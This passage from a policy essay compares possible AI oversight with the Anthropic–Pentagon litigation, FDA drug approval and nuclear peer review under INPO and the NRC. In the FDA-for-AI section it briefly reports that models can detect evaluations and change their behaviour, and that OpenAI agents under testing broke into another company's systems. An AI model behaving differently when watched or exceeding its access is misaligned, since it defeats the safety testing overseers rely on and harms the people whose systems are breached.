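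Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the ground that the statute did not authorise the action, so she did not reach the free speech question. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Law&Crime reported that her questions focused on whether words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" require a bad actor. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Kevin Frazier supports a narrow reading and criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

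The majority's doubts about reliability could also apply very widely. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing Katsas called the model unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But in California the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI model. If unpredictability is enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any AI supplier. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

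On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to hear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now, Anthropic has won against one designation but remains subject to the other.

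### A veto or a check

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues that Anthropic was claiming a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what capabilities they have. There is also a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president who wages war badly but can't remove Amodei or Musk.

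The opposing view is that a supplier's refusal is a check on the state. "All lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it sounds when the law is old and the officials who want to use the technology also interpret the law. A government that needs many people's cooperation to watch its citizens has to persuade them. AI could remove much of that need, and a supplier's refusal restores a little of it. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

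Neither description fits every refusal, so it helps to look at what the government can still do after a particular refusal. That depends partly on whether the company set its terms before anyone relied on the product. Anthropic's two restrictions were in its terms from the start, and the Pentagon accepted them for some time. Musk says the Crimea limit also existed beforehand, but Ukrainian commanders couldn't plan an attack around a limit they didn't know about. If Reuters is right about Kherson, troops lost a service they already had.

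The strongest evidence against Anthropic on this point is an exception it offered. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask permission to cross one of the two lines. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an official would need the company's permission during an operation, and the answer could depend on who took the call. The fixed prohibition was stricter but less like a veto, because the military could plan around it. An unnamed Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in one operation, although nobody at the company tried to stop it and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

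The technical difference between the products matters even more. SpaceX provides a continuing service that it can withdraw during a battle. Anthropic loses control of a model after handing it over, so a general who ignored the contract would still have a working model. Claude might refuse some requests because of its training, as the commercial version did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the Pentagon can test a model for such refusals and choose not to install it. Testing won't find every refusal, so that part of the majority's worry remains.

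A refusal is also closer to a veto when the government has no good alternative. Ukraine had no comparable substitute for Starlink in 2022. By contrast, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The military therefore lost a product it valued and had to spend time replacing it, but Anthropic's refusal probably didn't prevent it from doing anything for long. One supplier's refusal also gives Americans little protection if every other supplier accepts "any lawful use". If all the suppliers refused together, they would protect people better, but they would also look much more like an unelected legislature.

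Amodei published Anthropic's reasons before the deadline, so Congress and the public could judge them while the decision was still open. The public learned Musk's reasons about a year late, through a biographer who first got the story wrong. Published reasons also give legislators something to respond to. Congress could settle the underlying argument with a law on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and then neither Hegseth nor Amodei would have to set the limits.

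The courts have reviewed how the government reacted to Anthropic's restrictions, not whether the restrictions were wise. That is proper, because a company doesn't normally have to justify declining a contract, but it means Anthropic answered to no public forum for its choice of restrictions. If the government had used the Defense Production Act to try to compel Anthropic to supply an unrestricted Claude, a court might have had to decide how far elected officials can override a supplier. Hegseth raised the possibility of using the Act but chose to blacklist the company instead.

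That choice is a warning for anyone who wants more government oversight of AI companies. It is reasonable for a government to have the power to exclude a dangerous supplier, but by Lin's account, officials used it here to make an example of a critic. The official who assessed the risk was also the disappointed customer. The announcement came before the analysis, and Anthropic saw the reasons only after it sued. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company told the appeals court that the decision puts other firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

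Useful safeguards would include separating the people who assess risk from those who negotiate contracts, hearing the company before acting, and letting a court examine the evidence. The statutes already contain versions of some of these, but they work only if judges enforce them. At the hearing in California, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not say yes or no.

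## How drugs are approved and what prior approval costs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must allow a company to test a new drug on people and must then approve the drug before anyone can sell it. The company runs the tests, but the FDA influences their design, checks the data and makes the final decision. OpenAI also ran its own tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, but it set the standard and judged the results itself. FDA review has kept dangerous drugs off the market, but it has also delayed useful ones, and it depends on an agency that has been under heavy political pressure since 2025.

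### How the burden of proof moved to the seller

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a medicine without testing whether it was safe. That summer Harold Watkins, the chief chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company in Tennessee, developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug for infections such as strep throat. He dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's laboratory checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. More than 100 people who took it died, many of them children with sore throats.

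The FDA sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles, and they recovered most of the 240 gallons. The agency could seize the product only because its label was misleading. The name, Elixir Sulfanilamide, implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to act. The company's owner expressed regret but denied any responsibility.

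Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA had to act quickly to stop an unsafe drug, because a company could start selling it if the agency didn't object within 60 days.

The hardest test of that rule came in September 1960, when Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women in other countries were taking for morning sickness. The FDA reviewer, Frances Oldham Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more, which prevented the drug from going on sale by default. In a May 1961 letter quoted by Upworthy Science, she told Merrell that the burden of proof "lies with the applicant". That November the German maker withdrew thalidomide because of evidence that it caused severe birth defects, and Merrell gave up its application a few months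 later. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries but only about 17 in the United States, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*.

Those 17 cases exposed a gap in the 1938 law. Some of the mothers had obtained thalidomide abroad, but American doctors had also handed out samples that Merrell supplied for "investigation". Merrell needed no permission to supply them, and many patients didn't know they were taking an experimental drug.

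The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required companies to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people and to obtain the participants' consent. The FDA had to approve each drug explicitly. Companies also had to provide substantial evidence that a drug worked for its intended use, according to the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*.

A safety disaster led to a rule about effectiveness partly for political reasons, since Senator Estes Kefauver had already spent more than two years holding hearings on how companies priced and marketed drugs. The rule also makes sense for safety, because a small risk of liver failure may be acceptable in a drug that cures a deadly cancer, but not in a sleeping pill that doesn't work.

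### The steps to approval

A company begins with laboratory and animal tests. It sends the results to the FDA with a plan for human trials, and the agency has 30 days to block the trials. An ethics board must also approve the plan, and the FDA can halt a trial later if participants are in danger.

Human testing usually has three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, which provides the first real evidence of whether it helps. Phase 3 involves hundreds or thousands of patients. Researchers usually assign them at random to the new drug or an alternative, such as a dummy pill, and ideally neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which.

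Before the largest trials, the company and FDA staff normally agree on the endpoints, which are the results that will count as success. For a heart drug, the endpoint might be the number of deaths within three years. Agreeing in advance prevents a company from measuring twenty things and reporting only the one that improved. When the real outcome would take too long to observe, the FDA may accept a surrogate endpoint, such as whether a tumour shrinks.

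The company then submits its data in an application for approval. FDA reviewers can examine individual patient records, redo the statistics and inspect the factory. They aim to decide within about ten months of accepting an application for review, or six for a drug with priority.

In difficult cases the FDA may ask an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss the drug and vote in public. These committees include a consumer representative and sometimes a patient representative. Even these members may have indirect ties to drug companies, since by one estimate 68% of patient advocacy organisations take money from drug, device or biotechnology companies (*Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*). The committee can only advise, but the FDA usually agrees with it. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues found this pattern in the work of several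 independent research teams (*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, 2026). They caution that agreement doesn't prove influence, because the committee and the agency may reach the same conclusion from the same data.

An approval also covers the label, which lists the drug's uses, doses and risks. The company may promote the drug only for those uses, but doctors may prescribe it for others.

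Monitoring continues after approval because trials are too small to detect rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one person in 1,000. Among ten million users, that could still be thousands of people. Companies must report side effects, and the FDA searches health records for patterns. It can require new warnings or withdraw its approval. But AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the agency is much less effective at this stage. A company has less reason to cooperate once it has approval and revenue from the drug to protect.

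The FDA's control over experiments is at least as important as its control over sales. If the FDA could judge only the evidence companies chose to collect, a company could avoid awkward questions by never running the relevant trial. AI Now's study cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

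### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose companies bring 100 candidate drugs to their final trials, and 20 of them work, but nobody knows which. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, a common standard in drug trials. A good drug has an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call the power of the trial. On average, 16 of the 20 good drugs will pass, and so will 2 of the 80 useless ones.

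Now suppose the FDA relaxes its standard, so that a useless drug has a 10% chance of passing and a good one has a 90% chance. Then 18 good drugs and 8 useless ones pass. Patients gain two good drugs, but nearly a third of the new drugs on sale don't work, and doctors have no easy way to tell which.

Approving a useless drug costs patients money and exposes them to side effects. It can also kill them if they take it instead of something that works. Rejecting a good drug leaves people sick who could have been well. A lenient standard might be better for a fatal disease with no treatment, and a strict one for high blood pressure, where doctors already have many good drugs. Larger trials can reduce both kinds of mistake, but they take longer, so patients who would benefit from the drug have to wait.

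The public notices a harmful approval much more easily than a mistaken rejection, which gives officials a reason to be too cautious. Someone injured by an approved drug has a diagnosis and may have a lawyer, while a patient who dies because a good drug arrived three years late has probably never heard of it. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who worked on the definition of capture, argues that the FDA is especially careful when approving a harmful drug would badly damage its reputation.

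Patients can change this by organising, as people with AIDS did in the 1980s. Carpenter studied approvals between 1977 and 2000 and found, according to Forrest and colleagues, that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease had wealthier advocacy groups and more media coverage. This pressure probably corrected some excessive caution, but it also favoured patients who were good at getting attention.

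### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure the cost of the 1962 law, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Peltzman used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. The actual number fell from around 40 a year to about 16, far below the prediction. Peltzman also used sales to estimate how much patients valued new drugs, and found little evidence that the law had spared them many useless ones. Peltzman concluded that the law did more harm than good, costing patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on prescription drugs.

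The law probably caused only part of the fall in new drugs. The number had begun to decline before 1962, and it also fell in other countries. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. They found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. The comparison suggests that regulation substantially reduced the number of new drugs, though by less than Peltzman's figures imply.

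Counting drugs also treats a breakthrough and a minor variation on an existing pill as equal losses. Measuring value by sales is a more serious problem, because it assumes that doctors and patients can tell whether a drug works, and Congress required trials because it doubted that they could. A useless drug may sell well for years if most patients would have recovered anyway.

### Vioxx and Aduhelm

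The painkiller Vioxx shows how approval can fail to prevent harm. The FDA approved it in 1999, and its maker, Merck, promoted it as easier on the stomach than older drugs. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 patients found several times as many heart attacks among those taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA negotiated with Merck over the label, which did not warn of the trial's result until 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo.

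About 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx by then. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Graham blamed the agency's culture, and in *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?* described the FDA as "an entire institution whose mission is to approve drugs and make industry happy". Another factor was that the agency had little legal power once a drug was approved, so it had to bargain with Merck over the warning. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale. Merck paid $4.85 billion to settle patients' lawsuits.

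Doubts about Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, arose before it was approved. Biogen, the manufacturer, stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. A later analysis found that patients on a high dose in one trial had declined slightly more slowly, but the other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the better trial was good enough to be the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes.

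The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway in June 2021. It relied on a surrogate endpoint, the reduction of a protein called amyloid in the brain, although scientists disagreed about whether removing amyloid helped patients think or remember. Three committee members resigned. A congressional inquiry later found that the review was "atypical" and involved inappropriate collaboration between the agency and the company.

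Few patients took the drug. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for it outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. AI Now's study calls doctors and insurers a second line of defence for cases like this, when the regulator hasn't been rigorous enough. But doctors and insurers need trial results to play this role, and the results existed only because the law had required Biogen to run the trials.

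The FDA has also been asking its committees for advice less often. They reviewed 59% of newly approved drugs in 2011 and 6% in 2021, according to a study that Forrest and colleagues cite. Some of the decline may reflect easier cases, but the FDA also avoids the embarrassment of an unfavorable vote when it doesn't ask for one.

### Who pays the reviewers

Until 1992 taxpayers funded drug reviews, and the reviews were slow. That year the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge companies in return for meeting review deadlines. The fee for an application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to nearly $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians. In the 2025 fiscal year, industry fees provided over 70% of the agency's budget for human drugs.

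A company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the concern is how the agency sets its priorities, not that the fee buys approval. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry in private, as *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* describes. Patients and researchers meet separately with the agency, but only the industry has to agree to the final commitments. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* reports that the most recent commitments included more staff and earlier meetings with companies, both of which the industry praised.

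The fees coincided with faster reviews. The typical approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 within two years of the fee law. Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that every 100 extra staff cut approval times by about 3.3 months, and that big or politically active companies gained no special advantage. This suggests Congress could have achieved much the same speed by paying for the staff itself. The economist Mary Olson found that the fee law cut review times by 34% even after accounting for extra resources, so the law's deadlines probably mattered too.

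Deadlines may also have made some decisions worse. In 2012 Carpenter and colleagues studied drugs approved since 1950 and found that approvals clustered just before deadlines. Drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to need severe warnings or to leave the market for safety reasons. Part of the pattern may arise because difficult drugs take longer to review, but rushed reviews are also a plausible cause. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* cites researchers who argue that repeated negotiations have led the FDA to accept weaker evidence.

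The evidence for capture is weaker than one might expect given the size of the fees. Forrest and colleagues found only 15 studies of what influences approvals besides trial data, and more than half came from the research programmes of Carpenter and Olson. Public funding would still be better, because it would end the industry's special role in the negotiations without reducing the number of reviewers. But if Congress ended the fees without replacing the money, reviews would be slower and possibly less careful.

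### The FDA's independence in 2025 and 2026

Recent threats to the FDA's independence have come mainly from the government. In April 2025 the Trump administration cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs, more than one in six, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*. Perrone (2026), in *FDA Commissioner Dr. Marty Makary announced his resignation after a rocky year*, reports that nearly all of the agency's senior career officials left within a year and that the drug centre had six directors in that time. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*.

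Political appointees also became more involved in scientific decisions. Vinay Prasad, the head of the vaccine centre, repeatedly overruled staff to restrict eligibility for COVID-19 vaccines. In February 2026 he refused to consider a flu vaccine from Moderna. The FDA reversed this only after the company threatened a formal challenge and asked the White House to intervene. Axios' *FDA reaches "tipping point" after high-level departures* (2025) reported that twelve former commissioners from both parties had warned in December 2025 that the upheaval could endanger Americans' health. Janet Woodcock, a former acting commissioner, told Precision Medicine Online she had heard that staff were under pressure to make particular decisions about products. Her account is second-hand, but Richard Pazdur, who briefly led the drug centre in 2025, also said that the barrier protecting reviewers from politics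 had failed.

The commissioner, Marty Makary, made one major change without formal rulemaking or guidance. For many drugs, the FDA had traditionally wanted two successful pivotal trials, the large trials that provide the main evidence for approval. In February 2026 Makary announced in a two-page journal article that one would normally be enough, according to Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026). The change was less radical than it sounds, because the agency had already accepted single trials for many cancers and rare diseases. In the example of 100 drugs, two independent trials at the strict standard would let through about 13 good drugs and almost no useless ones, compared with 16 and 2 for a single trial. Reasonable people could prefer either policy, but an official shouldn't choose between them in a journal article that a successor can ignore.

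Makary resigned in May 2026. *F.D.A. Commissioner Marty Makary Resigns After Weeks of Pressure* (Jewett, 2026) cites four people familiar with the matter, who said he resigned over the administration's decision to authorise fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, which the FDA also regulates. Vaping executives had complained to President Trump that Makary was blocking their products. The case shows how an industry can get around a regulator by appealing to the regulator's boss, though a single case doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires a pattern.

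The FDA still has no permanent head. In November the White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, who had lost support in the Senate over vaccines, abortion drugs and flavoured vapes (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*). The acting commissioner then resigned, effective 4 December. The new acting commissioner is Sara Brenner, an adviser to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. (Scripps News, 2026, *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner named acting FDA commissioner*). The FDA keeps all its legal powers, but its scientists have less protection from politicians than those powers suggest.

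### An approval agency for AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems. Many others have since proposed an "FDA for AI". AI Now studied the idea, drawing on a workshop with experts on drugs and AI, and took no position on whether to create such an agency. It argues that the FDA is powerful because a drug company can't earn anything from a drug without approval, whereas large technology companies can treat fines as a routine expense.

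The comparison with drug approval works best for AI products with a specific purpose. A hospital model that checks drug doses has a clear job, so a regulator can count how many dangerous combinations it misses. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, most of them to read medical images. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates this system strong on accountability because manufacturers must provide information and answer questions, and the FDA can recall their devices. This is one researcher's rating, but the reasons are sound.

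A drug's ingredients stay the same from year to year, but a developer may update a general-purpose model every few weeks, and customers can connect it to new tools that change what it can do. The FDA partly solves this problem for medical devices by letting manufacturers describe future changes and how they will test them. This could work for a developer's planned updates, but it wouldn't cover a customer who gives an approved model access to a company's bank accounts, unless the approval restricted such uses.

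Endpoints are a bigger problem. AI Now's study points out that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, so nobody can test whether it is safe and effective for all of them. A regulator could instead test for a few severe dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but it still would not know its error rates. Random assignment lets statisticians calculate how often a useless drug will pass a trial by chance, but they have no comparable way to calculate how often a deceptive model will pass a safety test. A drug has the same effect whether or not anyone is measuring it, whereas Rost notes that recent models can detect evaluations and change their behaviour.

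Small numbers of tests are also less reassuring for AI than for drugs. A model that passes 3,000 safety tests could still fail once in 1,000 uses, much like the drug with the undetected side effect. But a side effect harms patients one at a time, and doctors can stop prescribing the drug once they notice a pattern. A single failure by an AI agent with access to a power grid could harm many people before anyone noticed.

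AI can also be dangerous before anyone sells it. An untested drug in a laboratory freezer threatens nobody outside the laboratory, but thieves could steal an unreleased AI model, or the developer's own staff could misuse it. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in 2026 were still being tested. A rule requiring approval only before sale would have applied too late, so the FDA's control over experiments is probably a better guide for AI than its control over the market.

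*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system of this kind, modeled mainly on aircraft certification. Anyone planning to train a model using more than a set amount of computing power would first need permission, and would have to predict the model's abilities and show that its security was adequate. During training, the regulator and the company would agree on safety requirements and on experiments to test them. The company could release the model only after passing these tests, and the regulator could attach conditions. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that companies might secretly use unapproved models internally, that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements, and that computing power is a crude guide to danger. These gaps are serious, but they matter less for permission to train than for permission to release, because a regulator can check whether a company protects its models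 from theft without knowing everything the models can do.

In 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that companies should release AI models once they are "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Tech Jacks Solutions reports. The White House's June order set up only a voluntary process. In May, *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons 2026) had argued that mandatory government vetting would do little for security while harming innovation and competition. Peltzman's study supports part of this worry, because approval would delay useful models as well as dangerous ones, and the people who missed out would be as hard to see as those who miss out on delayed drugs.

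The Cato Institute (2026) raises a different objection, that an approval agency would probably punish companies the government dislikes. The James Madison Institute gives the example of China, where officials turned a simple register of AI products into a licence that depends partly on political content. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that the risk exists in the United States too. To guard against it, an American agency would need to publish its safety requirements before testing, give written reasons for each refusal, allow appeals to a court, and have a head whom the president couldn't easily fire. The FDA has versions of the first three safeguards, but the president can fire its commissioner at will.

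## Nuclear power under public licensing and industry peer review

An American company needs a federal licence to build or run a nuclear reactor. Since 1979, reactor operators have also inspected one another through a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which keeps its ratings of plants confidential. INPO has helped improve some badly run plants. That makes it an attractive model for AI companies, but it relies on a public regulator that can shut a reactor down, and it developed among companies that had little reason to hide their methods from each other.

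### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible both for helping the new industry grow and for deciding whether each reactor was safe enough to license. Refusing a licence therefore set back the agency's own programme. The conflict became public in the early 1970s, during hearings on the emergency systems that flood an overheating reactor with water. Some of the AEC's own experts doubted that the systems would work as designed, and the agency had not welcomed their doubts.

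In 1974 Congress made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for licensing and safety rules, and gave the promotion of nuclear power to a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. According to The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), Congress had concluded that setting standards and granting licences went badly when mixed with politics and industry pressure. Five commissioners would run the NRC, and Congress expected that a president could fire them only for good reason, such as neglect of duty.

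The NRC combines several forms of outside review in one agency. A company must get the NRC's permission before building or running a reactor. The first operating licence lasts 40 years, so the NRC also needs to check a plant long after approving it. NRC employees called resident inspectors work at each plant every day. The agency limits how long they stay at a plant so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

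The NRC publishes most of what its inspectors find. *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), an NRC inspection report on a plant in Michigan, lists two findings of very low safety significance and gives the owner 30 days to contest them. The agency can also demand written answers from every operator at the same time.

The strongest power of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is to order a shutdown, which can cost a plant's owner a great deal in lost electricity sales, but it has seldom done so. GAO, the audit office of Congress, once counted five operating plants that the NRC had shut down over 25 years. The decisions looked inconsistent to GAO because the NRC had let other plants with similar problems keep running. A company could reasonably conclude that poor management would probably not lead to a shutdown.

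### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal water supply and shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to release pressure and stuck open. A control room light seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments as showing too much water in the system and cut back the emergency pumps. About half the core melted, but little radiation escaped.

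President Carter asked John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to lead an inquiry. The Kemeny Commission found that the operators' mistakes had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but it did not blame them alone. Their training was poor, their written procedures were confusing, and more than a hundred alarms had gone off in the first few minutes. The company that ran the plant lacked the expertise and staff to run it properly.

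The inquiry criticized the NRC just as harshly. The agency had concentrated on equipment and large failures, and had neglected small faults and human error. It also had no good system for learning from experience. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake with the pumps. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the firm that built both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but the firm had not done so by the time of the accident.

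The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, concluded that more rules wouldn't fix the industry's safety problems, because companies were treating compliance as if it were safety. It wanted the industry to set and enforce higher standards for itself. The utilities had already begun to plan an organization to do this, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in Atlanta in December 1979.

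### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO sends a team to each plant every year or two, usually for a couple of weeks. Some members are permanent staff, and in the early years many of those had served in the US Navy's nuclear programme. Others are peers on loan from other companies, such as maintenance managers. The team watches people work, including in the control room, and compares what it sees with the best practice it knows of elsewhere. NRC inspectors mainly check whether a plant meets the legal minimum, while an INPO team can criticise a plant that has broken no rule.

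At the end of the inspection, the team presents its findings to the company's chief executive in person. INPO also gives the plant an overall grade, which in the 1980s ran from 1 (best) to 5. A plant with a low grade gets a follow-up visit, and its next inspection comes sooner.

INPO can't fine anyone or close a plant, so it relies heavily on embarrassment. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes the method in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of INPO. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all the nuclear utilities and showed them every plant's grade. An executive who might have dismissed a regulator's critical report had to sit among his peers while they saw that his plant was near the bottom.

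Insurance adds a financial incentive to do well in INPO's inspections. The NRC requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of cover for stabilising and cleaning up the plant after an accident, and only one insurer provides it, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The utilities own that insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL has asked to see INPO's reports as a condition of insurance, so it learns of bad inspections at plants that can't operate without its cover.

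The public doesn't see INPO's grades. INPO argues that workers speak more freely when their words won't appear in a newspaper, and the argument has some force, since inspectors rely on workers to admit small mistakes. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a consumer group, partly to protect the flow of information that companies give the government voluntarily. Still, INPO makes managers accountable to other managers, and the people who live near a plant take no part in the review even though they have the most at stake in its grade.

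### Peach Bottom

Rees uses the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to show how INPO handled a company that would not listen. The fullest record of the case is a January 1988 letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to a board committee at Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. The utility's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO had first warned the chief executive in December 1984 that performance was declining. A year later it gave Peach Bottom the lowest grade, 5, and Pate wrote that standards there were "unacceptably low". Managers were so defensive at the meeting afterwards that INPO sent a special letter about it. Pate went to Philadelphia in April 1986 to raise concerns privately. The NRC was complaining too, and its chairman met the chief executive that autumn. By November, INPO thought the plant had improved slightly and raised its grade to 4.

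On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The NRC learned of this from engineers whom the company had hired from General Electric to improve professionalism in the control room. They had complained to management first, without effect. INPO's inspectors had seen that the plant was badly run, but neither they nor the NRC's inspectors had found the worst problems.

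After the shutdown, senior managers still blamed the plant's staff. They sent the NRC a recovery plan in August, and Pate told a committee of the board that the plan would not fix problems that began at headquarters. The chief operating officer objected that an outside consultant had found the problems to be unique to the plant. The next day the consultant's president told Pate that the problems did begin at headquarters, and that his firm had told the company so weeks earlier. When INPO presented another set of findings in October, the chief executive asked why it was bringing up all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

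In December INPO asked to see the company's own investigation of the sleeping. The company refused until Pate insisted, in a long telephone call, that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts. INPO's manager found about seven inches of interview notes that nobody had analysed. Witnesses described one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and another when one person was there alone with the reactors running. Operators had also played video games and held rubber-band fights.

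Pate wrote to the board that the company's leaders were responsible and that nobody at headquarters seemed to have faced consequences, while operators and supervisors had lost their jobs. He asked for copies to go to NEIL, to the other utilities that owned shares of the plant and to the NRC. The president and the chief executive left the company within months. In April 1988, after what the NRC called "considerable prodding" by the agency and others, the company produced a recovery plan that dealt with its management. The plant began to restart in 1989, after two years shut down.

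INPO understood the problem well and explained it to the right people, but its warnings had little effect for more than two years. The NRC's order made delay expensive, and then INPO's letter gave the board a reason to act against its executives. The NRC could have kept the reactors closed indefinitely, but it is hard to imagine it criticizing the company's culture so bluntly to the board and the directors treating that criticism as the opinion of fellow professionals.

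### Why the utilities cooperated

The main reason was that, after Three Mile Island, utilities believed a serious accident at any American plant could turn the public against all of them. The title of Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk. A well-run company therefore had a selfish reason to care about a badly run one several states away.

The utilities also had little to lose by helping each other. In the 1980s most were regional monopolies whose prices were set by state officials. A household in Philadelphia couldn't switch to a supplier in Chicago, so a Chicago utility lost no customers by teaching Peach Bottom how to train its operators. A utility could often recover the cost of improvements through its rates. Good operation also paid for itself, because a well-maintained reactor breaks down less often. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential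 output around 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. INPO contributed to this improvement, as did the NRC, better equipment and the sale of weak plants to more experienced operators.

Peach Bottom illustrates the third condition, a regulator with the power to stop a company that ignored its peers. The NRC also gave utilities a reason to support INPO, since they could expect more rules if the industry failed to police itself.

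Competition has grown since Rees wrote. Many plants now sell electricity in wholesale markets, and seven of the 13 American reactors that closed between 2013 and 2022 could not compete there, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). INPO survived this change, but these plants compete mainly with gas, wind and solar power, and knowing a reactor's safety practices would not help a rival take its customers.

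### Price-Anderson

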